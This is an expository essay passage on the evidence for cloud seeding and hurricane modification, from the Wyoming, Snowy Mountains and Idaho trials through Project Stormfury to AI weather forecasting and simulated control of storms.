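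Some of these calculations are known to be weak. When modellers divided the air into boxes about 2 km wide, they strongly underestimated how far silver iodide rises from generators on the ground. With boxes 100 metres wide, they came within 50% of the measured amounts, but these simulations took too much computing to run for many storms. Those measurements came from clear days, because aircraft can't safely fly close to mountain peaks in cloud. Geerts and Rauber add that supercooled water is among the hardest things for these models to predict. Predictions of it vary widely between model versions, and few instruments measure it.

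The range of 3 to 7% therefore shows how much the results of the 72 versions differed, and an error common to all of them would not widen it. Rauber and colleagues write that such simulations need extensive checking against observations before they count as convincing evidence. Computers had become 100 to 1,000 times faster in the decade before their review, which made the 9,000 runs possible. An AI could run many millions more, but the assumptions shared by all the versions would still need testing in real clouds.

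### A repeated trial in the Snowy Mountains

Australian researchers had a more encouraging result in the Snowy Mountains. A first trial there, from 1955 to 1963, found a 19% increase in precipitation that was statistically significant at the 5% level. A confirmatory trial from 2005 to 2009 collected 107 cases and found an increase that was not statistically significant.

The researchers then noticed that the generators had run for only a few hours in some cases. When they kept only cases in which the generators had run for more than 45 hours in total, precipitation was 14% higher in both the main target area and a larger area around it. Chance alone would produce a result this strong in about 8 of 100 trials for the main area and 3 of 100 for the larger one. It is reasonable to expect little effect from little seeding, but the Climax team also had a reasonable explanation for a subgroup it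 chose after seeing the data.

The Australians ran another confirmatory trial from 2010 to 2013 rather than rely on the subgroup. Before it began, they changed the rules for starting a case to avoid periods with little precipitation or weak wind, when seeding had seemed to do little. This time the increase was 12 to 16% in two target areas. It was significant at the 3% level in the northern area and the 6% level in the southern one.

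In their review, Rauber and colleagues count the Australian increases as statistically significant. But Geerts and Rauber, who both worked on that review, wrote three years later that the Snowy Mountains project had fallen short of the significance level it set in advance. The 107 cases they cite are from the trial that ended in 2009, but the southern result from the later trial also narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The later trial is good evidence that seeding works in those mountains, though a third confirmatory trial would make the evidence much stronger.

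Chemical evidence also indicates that silver iodide started some of the ice crystals in the snow. During some of the seeding, generators released indium oxide alongside the silver iodide. Indium oxide particles do not start ice crystals, so they reach the ground only if falling snow sweeps them up. If the silver iodide had reached the ground only in this way, similar proportions of the two would have arrived, but the snow contained more silver than that.

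The Australians probably succeeded where the Wyoming team did not because seeding had a larger effect there. Detecting a 5% increase takes about eight times as many cases as detecting a 14% one. Clouds over the Snowy Mountains have much warmer bases than Wyoming's, so the Australian figure can't be assumed to hold in Wyoming. That figure also covers only periods that met the trial's entry rules, and the increase over a whole winter would be smaller if the other periods gained less.

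### Radar lines over Idaho

In 2017, scientists in Idaho set out to observe cloud seeding as it happened instead of comparing precipitation totals afterwards. Their project was called SNOWIE, short for Seeded and Natural Orographic Wintertime Clouds: The Idaho Experiment. Orographic clouds form when air rises over mountains. The National Science Foundation contributed nearly $3.5 million, and the electricity company Idaho Power supplied the seeding aircraft and many of the ground instruments.

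The seeding aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, burning some silver iodide flares behind its wings and dropping others through the cloud. As the wind carried each line of particles away, the seeded air formed a zigzag. Supercooled droplets are too small for most radar to detect, but ice crystals show up clearly once they have grown. In three of the 18 seeding cases, the radar showed bright zigzag lines downwind of the aircraft, where it had shown almost nothing before.

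On one pass through one of the lines, a research aircraft measured 3 to 20 ice particles per litre of air, some of them 4 mm across. Just upwind of the line, nearly all the particles were liquid droplets less than 0.05 mm across. On another flight, the scientists followed a plume of crystals until its lower edge reached the mountain.

Researchers had seen parts of this before. In 1975 Peter Hobbs, who later challenged the Israeli results, described three flights over the Cascade Mountains in which ice, silver and heavier snowfall appeared when and where he expected them. A study of two experiments in California's Sierra Nevada, published in 1990, reported new ice 5 to 10 minutes after seeding and heavier precipitation on the ground after 35 to 60 minutes. The Idaho team had more sensitive radar and showed the process far more clearly.

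This physical evaluation gave an answer quickly because the seeded clouds provided their own controls. The scientists could compare the air inside a line with the air beside it, and the cloud after seeding with the same cloud a few minutes earlier. A zigzag matching an aircraft's path was very unlikely to form naturally, so they did not need hundreds of randomised storms to rule out chance. They published the evidence for the mechanism in 2018, a year after the flights.

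In 2020 a team led by Katja Friedrich of the University of Colorado Boulder used the radar data to estimate how much snow had fallen in the three clear cases. The estimates ranged from about 100 acre-feet of water for 20 minutes of seeding to about 275 acre-feet for 24 minutes. An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and is about 1,230 cubic metres. Friedrich later told Ruby Mellen of National Geographic that the amount was "not as much as we hoped for" (*Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?*, 2026).

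### Why the clear cases do not give a winter's yield

At the rates measured in Idaho, 100 hours of seeding would produce roughly 30,000 to 70,000 acre-feet. That calculation assumes that every seeded hour would be like the three clear cases, which is doubtful because those storms were unusual. Their clouds held plenty of supercooled water and almost no snow was falling naturally, so the lines made by seeding stood out. In many of the other 15 cases, snow was already falling and could have hidden any such lines.

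Storms that are already producing snow might gain more from seeding, or less, or nothing. To estimate how much snow seeding adds over a winter, researchers have to know its effect in each kind of storm and how often each kind occurs. Their 18 cases came from one river basin and did not cover the full range of temperatures, winds and particles in the air. The snowfall amounts in the three clear cases are also somewhat uncertain, because researchers have to infer them from the strength of a radar echo. These estimates are hard to check on the ground because a single plume may pass between gauges.

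The effects of seeding from the ground are even harder to observe. In another Wyoming project, researchers observed 25 storms, usually for two hours without seeding and then for two hours with it, and compared the change with the change in nearby unseeded areas. Precipitation rose relative to those areas in most cases, but the radar did not show distinct lines like those in Idaho. The Idaho results, which came from seeding by aircraft, are therefore weak evidence of how much snow Wyoming's ground generators produced.

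Simulation could extend the results from single storms to a whole winter. In 2022 a team led by Lulin Xue simulated one of the three clear Idaho cases and reproduced roughly how much snow seeding had added and where it fell. The team first had to adjust the wind upstream of the mountains until the model reproduced the natural cloud. Geerts and Rauber expect such errors to matter less over a whole season because they partly average out. But matching one storm after an adjustment is weak evidence that a model could predict the hundreds it would have to.

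Leading researchers have moved towards this approach. In 2019, Rauber and colleagues wrote that progress required a new confirmatory trial using the full range of modern instruments. By 2022, Geerts and Rauber thought that most randomised trials would cost too much and take too long. They recommended studying more individual storms in detail and using the results to improve simulations of whole seasons.

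A very capable AI would probably take the same route, because one well-observed storm can test many steps of a simulation, while each storm in a randomised trial only adds one number to an average. Nobody has worked out how many well-observed storms the AI would need, but they would have to cover warm and cold clouds, strong and weak winds, and clean and dusty air, and some combinations may not occur in a given winter. Even so, observing enough storms might take a few winters instead of fifty.

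### Current estimates and poor records

In a 2024 assessment, GAO found estimates of extra precipitation ranging from 0 to 20%. The estimates vary partly because they are percentages of different baseline amounts. If seeding adds 0.2 inches, the increase is 200% for a storm that would have brought 0.1 inches without seeding, but 20% for one that would have brought 1 inch.

| Place and method | Estimated increase | What the percentage refers to |
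|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, randomised trial | 3%, not distinguishable from zero | Precipitation in the 118 trial cases |
| Wyoming, simulations | 5% | Precipitation in storms with supercooled water |
| Wyoming, simulations | 1.5% | Precipitation in all storms over six winters |
| Snowy Mountains, randomised trial of 2010–13 | 12–16% | Precipitation in periods that met the entry rules |
| Kern River, California, comparison with an unseeded basin | 12% | A full year's streamflow |

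The Kern River estimate comes from a non-randomised comparison that Bernard Silverman made in the 2000s. He used the flow of a neighbouring river to predict what the Kern would have carried without seeding. The two rivers had matched closely in unseeded years, which strengthens the comparison, but their relationship may have changed over time. Silverman warned against reading the result as a test of statistical significance.

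The evidence for summer seeding is weaker. GAO describes a study of North Dakota's programme that made nine comparisons between 1977 and 2018 and found an average increase of 3%, but seven of the comparisons were inconclusive. GAO also heard that unseeded comparison areas are becoming harder to find as seeding spreads, and that climate change makes older records less reliable for estimating what would have fallen naturally. Operators often evaluate their own work, and some may report only good results to keep their contracts.

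Little of the record from decades of commercial seeding in the United States is usable, so it may not make up for the shortage of trials, even if a better reasoner could find answers in old data, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. American operators have had to report their work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) since the early 1970s, but GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) shows that NOAA's public database held 1,084 files in February 2025, the earliest from 1999. NOAA officials did not know where some of the older reports were.

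GAO checked a representative sample of 111 files. It estimated that 78% of the reports filed before a project began had at least one error, as did 21% of those filed during or after a project. About a third of the initial reports had no map, and about another third had an incomplete one. The form for recording how much chemical an operator used does not specify a unit, and operators decide whether to count the whole flare or only its active ingredient. NOAA can fine operators who knowingly fail to report but has never done so. It agreed with GAO's three recommendations, but GAO lists all three as still open.

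The missing maps matter most for reanalysis, because they should show which areas an operator seeded and which it didn't. Without them, an analyst may mistake a seeded valley for an unseeded control. An AI could recover some of the missing information from other sources, since four of the ten states that GAO checked had published seeding activities that were missing from NOAA's database. But even perfect records could mislead an analyst, because operators seed the storms they think most promising, and those storms would differ from unseeded ones even if seeding did nothing.

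### Half the effect from the same data

Good records from a randomised trial can yield new information years later. Tho, Chambers and Welsh (2026), in *Bias-Adjusted Attribution Estimation for Rainfall Enhancement Trials*, reanalysed a trial that ran in the mountains of Oman from 2013 to 2018. Instead of silver iodide, the trial used high-voltage wires on the ground to charge particles in the air, in the hope that the particles would rise into clouds and help droplets merge. By the end there were ten of these ionisers and 201 rain gauges. A random schedule switched on half of the ionisers each day.

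A few very wet days can dominate an average, so analysts often work with the logarithm of rainfall. Suppose that b is the effect of the ionisers on that scale. The rain that would have fallen without them is then

natural rain = measured rain × e^(−b)

If the estimate of b has variance v, the formula overstates the natural rain by an average factor of e^(v/2), because an error in one direction raises the result more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. Tho and colleagues correct this bias by multiplying the result by e^(−v/2), calculated separately for each gauge and day. If no active ioniser was upwind of a gauge on a given day, b and v are both zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

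An earlier method, which Chambers and others published in 2022, applied a factor of 0.945 at every gauge. It therefore attributed 5.5% of the rain to the ionisers even at gauges where every upwind ioniser was switched off. The estimated increase across the trial was 12.5% with that method and is 6.7% with the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 12.9%. When Tho and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a known effect, the new method's 95% intervals contained the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 23% for the old method's.

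The correction required better statistics but no new rainfall data, so a very capable AI could probably have made it as soon as the trial ended. The remaining estimate still warrants caution because the analysis includes only gauges that recorded some rain, on the grounds that ionisers can increase rain but not create it. If the ionisers affected whether a gauge recorded any rain, the trial has the same weakness as those at Whitetop and in Florida, where seeding may have influenced which cases were counted.

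### Rainmaker's claim in Alaska

The best-known new company in the field is Rainmaker, a Californian start-up founded in 2023 that seeds clouds with drones. Rainmaker says in its *Validation Report* (2026) that it "successfully validated" its method over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula on 22 and 23 August 2026. Its two drones flew seven missions in about three hours and released 19 flares containing about 374 grams of silver iodide. Rainmaker says that it found seven matching signatures on weather radar and that the seeding produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of new precipitation, with a mean of 57.6. It used a method similar to that of Friedrich's team.

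Those figures are Rainmaker's own, published the day after the flights. Conditions were also less favourable for a clear test than in the three best Idaho cases. Rainmaker states that natural precipitation was weakening but still falling when the signatures appeared, so it had to separate the seeded rain from rain that would have fallen anyway. Its instruments detected supercooled water only intermittently, and the cloud tops had already turned to ice. Seven signatures in the right places at the right times would still be good evidence that seeding changed the clouds, but the amount of water it produced is much less certain.

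Friedrich sees promise in seeding with drones, but she told National Geographic that she is sceptical of Rainmaker's numbers. She also worries that people are overselling cloud seeding because of the water crisis. Idaho Power puts the average gain from its programme at about 10%. Derek Blestrud, an atmospheric scientist there, pointed out that drought years are the worst time to seed because they bring fewer storms. A Swiss expert similarly says in *Why artificial rain is not a solution to drought* (Jorio, 2026) that seeding cannot prevent drought.

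In October the local government on the Kenai Peninsula introduced a permit process for weather modification. Applicants must describe the chemicals and flares they plan to use, and how often and how long they will fly (O'Hara 2026, *Kenai Peninsula Borough Assembly enacts weather modification permit process*). If operators everywhere had to file such details accurately, analysts would have much better data than NOAA's files provide.

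Drones could also make a proper trial faster. They can fly in icy clouds without endangering a pilot, and a large fleet could work over many mountain ranges at once. If Rainmaker randomly chose which suitable clouds to seed and published every result, it might collect far more than Wyoming's 20 cases a winter. It would still need enough storms to seed, and gauges or radar good enough to measure the snow in each place.

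## Project Stormfury and the attempt to weaken hurricanes

From 1962 to 1983 the US government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. Hurricanes are rarer than winter storms, and an experiment on one can endanger a city. Counting a first attempt in 1961, the project's scientists seeded four hurricanes on eight days. They could not tell from those days whether seeding worked, and researchers answered the question by observing unseeded hurricanes.

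### Moving the eyewall outward

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the calm eye. Moist air spirals inward near the sea surface and rises in this ring, and the heat released as its vapour condenses drives the storm. Robert Simpson, who became the project's first director, thought the rising air must carry large amounts of supercooled water. *The National Hurricane Research Project* (Dorst, 2007) traces this belief to ice that built up on an aircraft in 1947 and to a colleague's view of Hurricane Donna from a jet in 1960.

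Simpson first proposed to freeze the water in the eyewall itself. The heat would lower the air pressure where it changed most steeply, which would even out the pressure and slow the wind. Computer simulations by Stanley Rosenthal, a scientist at the government's hurricane laboratory, counted against this idea, and by 1969 the project had adopted a different one:

1. Aircraft drop silver iodide into the clouds just outside the eyewall.
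2. Supercooled water in those clouds freezes and releases heat.
3. The warmed clouds grow and take in moist air that would otherwise have reached the eyewall.
4. The old eyewall decays, and a new one forms farther from the centre.
5. The peak wind falls because the air now circles at a greater distance.

The last step relies on angular momentum. If air keeps its angular momentum as it spirals inward, its speed multiplied by its distance from the centre stays constant. Air that would reach 100 knots at 10 miles from the centre would reach only 83 knots at 12 miles. Friction with the sea makes the calculation approximate.

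Even a small reduction in wind speed would have been valuable, because a hurricane's destructive power rises quickly with the speed of its winds. Cecil Gentry, who directed the project in 1969, estimated that ten more years of research would save ten times what it cost if it reduced the damage from one severe hurricane by 10%.

### About two eligible hurricanes a year

In 1947 an earlier government project dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was heading out to sea. The storm then turned and struck Savannah, Georgia, and many people blamed the seeding. According to Senesac's *Almost Science Fiction*, the episode set back such research for more than a decade.

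Stormfury's scientists could therefore seed a hurricane only if forecasters saw at most a 10% chance of its centre coming within 50 miles of populated land in the next 24 hours. The rule also had a scientific purpose, since land disrupts a hurricane and would have hidden any effect of seeding. The storm had to be within range of the aircraft too, and the scientists wanted an intense one with a well-formed eye.

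U.S. Navy and ESSA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), the project's annual report for 1969, counts how many past storms met the rule. (ESSA became NOAA in 1970.) Between 1954 and 1969, 34 hurricanes qualified in the main season, from August to October, or about two a year. None qualified in 1967 or 1968, although 13 hurricanes formed in the Atlantic and adjacent waters in those years. Shortening the 24 hours to 18 would have added eight storms over the whole period.

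According to an estimate in the same report, the change in an unseeded hurricane's top wind over 12 hours had a standard deviation of about 12%. By the rule of thumb for trial sizes, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 46 hurricanes, split evenly between two groups. At two hurricanes a year, that is more than 20 years, though seeding some storms on two separate days would shorten it. Detecting a reduction of 3 to 5% would take roughly 200 to 500 hurricanes in total, in line with Senesac's statement that proof would have needed several hundred experiments.

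People caused part of this scarcity. Under the 1969 rule, 13 hurricanes between 1962 and 1969 qualified for seeding, but the project seeded only two. Dorst attributes this to technical problems and an operating area that was smaller before 1967. About five typhoons a season also qualified in the western Pacific, within reach of Guam and Okinawa. Including them would have cut the 22 years to about six, but politics and fear of liability kept the project out of the Pacific. An AI that did not care about liability could have seeded storms there, though it would still have needed several years to get enough of them.

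### The results from Hurricane Debbie

The project's best chance came in August 1969, when Hurricane Debbie passed within range of its base in Puerto Rico. On 18 August, five Navy jets crossed the eye about two hours apart, and each dropped 208 canisters of silver iodide from the eyewall outward. Other aircraft measured the wind at 12,000 feet. The top wind speed fell 31%, from 98 knots (113 mph) before the first seeding to 68 knots (78 mph) five hours after the last. Debbie regained its strength the next day. The crews repeated the experiment on 20 August, and the top wind speed fell 15%, from 99 to 84 knots.

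These were the largest changes on any of the eight days. The figures below for Esther, Beulah and Debbie come from the 1969 annual report. The account of Ginger comes from *Project STORMFURY* (Weickmann, 1978), a critical review by a NOAA scientist.

| Hurricane | Date | Change in top wind | How the seeding went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esther | 16 September 1961 | −10% | One seeding of the eyewall |
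| Esther | 17 September 1961 | 0% | Most silver iodide fell in clear air |
| Beulah | 23 August 1963 | 0% | Silver iodide missed the tall clouds |
| Beulah | 24 August 1963 | −14% | One seeding of the eyewall |
| Debbie | 18 August 1969 | −31% | Five seedings |
| Debbie | 20 August 1969 | −15% | Five seedings |
| Ginger | 26 and 28 September 1971 | No clear effect | Seeding of outer cloud bands in a weak storm |

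The winds fell on four of the eight days, and the scientists had a reason for discounting each of the other four. On two of those days the silver iodide missed, which was a sound reason. Their explanation for Hurricane Ginger was weaker. They suggested that they had overseeded the clouds, but Weickmann pointed out that the aim was to release heat, and too much silver iodide would still have released all the heat available.

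Debbie's results also matched a computer simulation by Rosenthal, in which seeding reduced the top wind at sea level by about 15%. Rosenthal had represented seeding by adding heat to the simulated storm, so his model could show what extra heat would do, but not whether real hurricanes contained enough supercooled water to supply it.

Robert Sheets, a scientist at the hurricane laboratory, calculated how much the results from the two days should change a person's mind about seeding. He compared two hypotheses. Under the first, a seeded storm's top wind changes by 0% on average, as he assumed it does in unseeded storms. Under the second, it falls by 10% on average. The standard deviation is 12% under both. By his method, a 30% fall is 5.7 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a 15% fall is twice as likely, so the two falls together are about 11 times as likely.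 Someone who began at even odds should become 92% confident that seeding worked, and a sceptic who began at 10% should move to 56%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes Debbie was a typical hurricane, and the project chose intense storms with well-formed eyes. If such storms lost an average of 10% of their wind speed without seeding, the factor of 11 would shrink to 1, and Debbie would provide no evidence about whether seeding works. Seeding more storms would not have solved this problem unless the project had randomised which storms it seeded.

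The project's advisory panel, five scientists outside the government, was more careful. In February 1970 it wrote that the results were encouraging but lay within the range of natural variability, and that too little was known about that variability. It added that nobody had measured how much supercooled water the eyewall contained between about 20,000 and 35,000 feet, and it gave such measurements top priority. One aircraft at Debbie was supposed to collect cloud data at those heights, but an engine fault kept it from climbing high enough.

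### Unseeded hurricanes did the same thing

NOAA acquired two new P-3 Orion research aircraft in 1976 and 1977. Scientists could follow a hurricane for days by alternating flights between the two planes, as they did with Anita in 1977, David in 1979 and Allen in 1980.

In 1982 Willoughby, Clos and Shoreibah described what researchers had observed on those flights. A second ring of cloud often forms around the eyewall, with its own peak in wind speed. The outer ring contracts, deprives the inner one of moisture and energy, and eventually replaces it. Meanwhile the storm often weakens or stops strengthening. Stormfury was meant to cause this same sequence. When Hurricane Luis went through it in 1995, NOAA called such natural cycles "virtually identical" to the expected result of the experiments.

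Eyewall replacement is most frequent in intense, symmetrical storms, the kind that Stormfury's researchers preferred. Terwey and Montgomery (2008), in *Secondary eyewall formation in two idealized, full-physics modeled hurricanes*, cite studies in which at least half of major tropical cyclones went through eyewall replacement, which scientists once thought was rare.

Debbie may have been one of them. On 20 August it had two eyewalls, about 10 and 20 nautical miles from the centre, each with its own wind peak. Only the fifth seeding took place beyond the outer peak, so the outer eyewall had apparently formed before the day's seeding could have produced it. The annual report describes the double eyewall but treats it as something that made the silver iodide harder to aim.

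Measurements inside the clouds undermined an earlier step in the hypothesis. Hugh Willoughby and three colleagues published a final assessment of Stormfury in 1985. According to NOAA's summary, it found that hurricanes contained too much natural ice and too little supercooled water for seeding to be likely to work. Weickmann had already explained why this was likely. Air in the eyewall rises fairly slowly, at 6 or 7 metres per second in Debbie, so much of its water turns to rain and falls out before reaching the freezing level.

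He also cited a calculation that seeding could add at most 2% to the heat a hurricane gets from condensation, an amount the storm would supply by itself in 31 seconds. That does not quite refute the hypothesis, because the scientists wanted the added heat to set off further cloud growth, which would release much more. But setting off that growth also required enough supercooled water.

Weickmann also made a weaker objection, that it was implausible for Debbie's winds to fall five hours after the last seeding. According to the annual report, the winds had been falling on average since shortly after the second seeding, and the five-hour mark was just when the crews took the final reading.

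The two discoveries removed the main reason to expect seeding to have an effect and the best evidence that it had one, though they don't prove that it did nothing to Debbie. Researchers made both discoveries without seeding another storm.

### What scientists could have known in 1962

Some of the evidence against the hypothesis was available before the project began. In Hurricane Daisy in 1958, tall, vigorous clouds covered only 1 to 4% of the area within 200 nautical miles of the eye. In Hurricane Donna in 1960, 78% of radar echoes reached no higher than 20,000 feet, only slightly above the freezing level. It was also well known that freezing a gram of water releases about 330 joules, whereas condensing a gram of vapour releases about 2,500. If each kilogram of air held one gram of supercooled water, as Weickmann assumed, freezing all of it would warm the air by only about a third of a degree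 Celsius.

But other evidence supported the hypothesis. An aircraft flying through Esther at 20,000 feet in 1961 met heavy icing, a sign of supercooled water. Within an hour of the first seeding, part of the storm disappeared from one radar, and even Weickmann thought seeding had probably caused this. A superintelligence with the records of 1962 would have had good reason to doubt the hypothesis, but someone would still have had to measure the supercooled water.

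Project Stormfury might have made the measurements with the aircraft of the time. The DC-6s that the laboratory began flying in 1960 could reach 23,000 feet, only 2,000 feet lower than the P-3s, and its jet could fly much higher. Instruments were probably the greater obstacle, since the laboratory was still improving its equipment for measuring cloud particles in 1968. A better planner would have put that work first. The project instead seeded three hurricanes before its advisers made the measurements their top priority.

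Eyewall replacement was easier to discover. It took about a day in Luis, and two DC-6s had observed Debbie almost continuously for most of a day. If half of all major hurricanes replace their eyewalls, following four from start to finish gives a 94% chance of seeing at least one replacement. The rule about populated land did not apply to flights that only observed, and the laboratory studied unseeded hurricanes in 1964, 1965 and 1966. With longer flights and a clear idea of what to look for, the laboratory could plausibly have answered the question by the late 1960s, more than ten years early, though this would still have taken several hurricane seasons.

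Those years would have been saved by rejecting an ineffective method sooner. Observations of untreated storms can show that a proposed mechanism lacks a necessary ingredient, or that an apparent success also happens naturally, but not that a new method works. Anyone with a better way to weaken hurricanes would have to try it on real ones, and, as in Idaho, a few clear cases would not be enough to measure the average effect.

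### What forecasters gained

While many of the available aircraft were busy with Debbie, Hurricane Camille strengthened rapidly in the Gulf of Mexico. Two Navy aircraft nearby could not enter Camille at a critical point, and an Air Force crew had to fly from California to measure the storm before it devastated the coast. Simpson complained to the vice president about the state of the aircraft. By Dorst's account, the resulting dispute eventually led to the purchase of the P-3s, whose flights discredited Stormfury's hypothesis.

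Those aircraft proved more useful for predicting hurricanes than for weakening them. In 1982 the laboratory's scientists began releasing dropsondes around hurricanes. These instruments measure the air as they fall, which let the scientists map the winds that steer a storm and feed the measurements directly into forecasting models. Senesac also credits Stormfury with advances in instruments and computer models, and writes that its observations still influence how forecasters work.

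## AI weather forecasting and simulated weather control

Hurricane forecasts have kept improving since Stormfury ended, recently much faster because of AI. The first AI weather models appeared around 2022. In the 2025 season they beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go at nearly every range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Nobody has made comparable progress in changing the weather. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, with no extra effort, while anyone trying to change a storm has to get a device to it and then work out what the storm would have done without it.

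### Learning from forty years of weather

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, learned mostly from reconstructions of past weather. Meteorologists make these by combining measurements with a physical model of the atmosphere, which fills in the gaps between measurements. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes training WeatherNext Cyclones on reconstructions for 1979 to 2018 and on more recent ones from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each reconstruction gives 84 values, such as the temperature and wind at different heights, at points about 28 km apart across the globe. That grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so the team added records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones, a term that covers both hurricanes and typhoons.

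The model takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as input and repeats the step until it has a 15-day forecast. During training it made two forecasts of each value, x₁ and x₂, and a computer scored them against the value y that actually followed:

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. The first part of the score is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the two forecasts differ. Without the second part, the model would score best by giving the same middling forecast twice, even when the weather is uncertain. If the forecasts differ by more than the real uncertainty, the added error raises the score by more than the gap lowers it.

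Forty years of weather data at six-hour steps provide about 58,000 examples, each covering the whole planet. Successive examples resemble each other, so they amount to fewer than 58,000 independent cases, but the Wyoming cloud-seeding trial got only 118 cases from six winters.

Unlike cloud-seeding researchers, who can't test a new idea on past clouds, the developers also had little need to wait for new storms. They settled the design using data up to 2022 and then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025, each time training the model only on earlier years. Old data helped ECMWF in the same way when its own AI model predicted storm strength very poorly. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for AI models' persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength. In tests on storms from 2025, it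 cut the error to a third of its previous size.

### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Physics-based models took roughly a decade to improve that much. At five days, the model's average error in a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of the US government's specialised hurricane model, which uses a far finer grid.

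The result for wind speed surprised scientists, who had thought that predicting a storm's strength required fine detail. Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse data contain more information about strength than anyone had recognised. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that old observations can contain answers nobody has found. It is also relevant to Amodei's expectation that even a very powerful AI would predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead, because physics-based forecasts were evidently at least a day short of the limit that chaos sets. Nobody knows how much further an AI could go.

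The model has also forecast storms well in real time. The Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026) cites the Hurricane Center's report on the 2025 season, which found that the model "slightly outperformed" the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Its lead was larger in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the Center's. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the Center's, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did best on strength.

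The Center aims for steady forecasts as well as accurate ones, because people plan evacuations around them and a forecast that keeps changing is hard to act on. As Hurricane Lowell neared Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions jumped around while the Center's moved steadily east.

AI developers did all this in about four years, but they relied on much slower work by others. People had to launch satellites, fly into storms and keep records for decades, and physicists had to build the models that turned those measurements into a complete picture of the atmosphere. WeatherNext can't start from raw measurements, so it still needs ECMWF to prepare such a picture before each forecast. A standard blend of physics-based models predicts wind speed better than WeatherNext at long range, and combining that blend with WeatherNext works better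 than the blend alone. A superintelligence in 1950 could not have trained WeatherNext, because nobody had yet made most of the measurements.

Even with the new forecasts, testing a way of weakening hurricanes would take more than one storm. The model's three-day wind forecasts are off by about 11 knots on average, so if a treated storm ended up 10 knots below its forecast, the difference could easily be forecast error.

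### Hoffman's small nudges

The chaos that limits forecasts might also make the weather easier to steer, because a small deliberate push would grow just as measurement errors do. If its effect doubled every two days, it would be 128 times as large after two weeks. The mathematician John von Neumann listed weather modification as a possible outcome when he sought funding for the first computer forecasts, made in 1950, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022).

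In 2002 Ross Hoffman, a scientist at the American firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research, proposed controlling the global weather through a series of small, precisely calculated nudges. His team tried to calculate some for Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992. They adapted a method that forecasters use every day, in which a computer looks for the smallest change to its estimate of the atmosphere that makes a model fit the latest measurements. Hoffman's team replaced the measurements with a wish, that the storm should be about 100 km further west six hours later. The computer then minimised

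cost = size of the change now + distance from the target in six hours

*Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, by Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, reports that the simulated storm moved west by the desired amount. A later study by Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, replaced the target position with an estimate of wind damage. In that estimate, damage began at winds of 25 metres per second and was total at 90, and places with valuable property were given more weight.

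The team admitted that the energy required was "very large". They considered heating the air with microwaves from a solar power station in orbit. At the intensity they assumed, a 6-gigawatt station would heat an area of only 2 by 2 km. If a nudge meant warming the lowest kilometre of air by half a degree over a square 100 km on each side, it would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ joules, which the station would need 11 days to deliver even with no losses. However, the team found that the nudges became smaller when the simulation was more detailed, so a better calculation could reduce the energy needed.

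A more basic problem is that these experiments treated the undisturbed simulation as reality, so the position and future motion of every parcel of air were known exactly. In the real atmosphere, measurement errors grow along with the effects of the nudge. A nudge much smaller than those errors shifts the outcome by much less than the forecast's uncertainty, so nobody can count on it to work. Hoffman expected smaller nudges to suffice as observation and prediction improved, and in that respect AI forecasting does bring control closer.

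### Control with an imperfect forecast

In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun designed a fairer test, called a control simulation experiment:

1. A computer runs one simulation that stands in for the real atmosphere.
2. The controller, a separate program, gets only imperfect measurements of that simulation and uses them to estimate its state.
3. From this estimate, the controller makes many forecasts with slightly different starting points.
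4. It compares the best forecast with the worst and uses the difference to design a nudge.
5. It applies the nudge to the first simulation, takes new measurements and starts again.

Miyoshi and Sun tested the method on three equations by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. A point that follows these equations traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings and switches between them unpredictably. With tiny nudges, they kept the point on one wing. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* quotes them as saying that controlling real weather this way would require the right nudges to be "within our engineering capability".

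Yohei Sawada of the University of Tokyo worked on the same equations in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024). He found that smaller nudges were enough if the controller planned further ahead, because the nudges had longer to grow. In the real atmosphere, however, planning further ahead means relying on a less accurate forecast.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) reported the first test on a realistic model of a cyclone. A controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the simulated storm's centre. Every hour for three days, it ran 100 forecasts and chose where to act next. The goal was to weaken the storm modestly by raising the pressure at its centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The controller succeeded in five of six versions of the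 experiment and failed in the one that restricted it to the smallest areas. In the versions with small interventions, it settled on drying patches of air about 250 km from the centre. This reduced the moisture reaching the eyewall, and the winds fell substantially.

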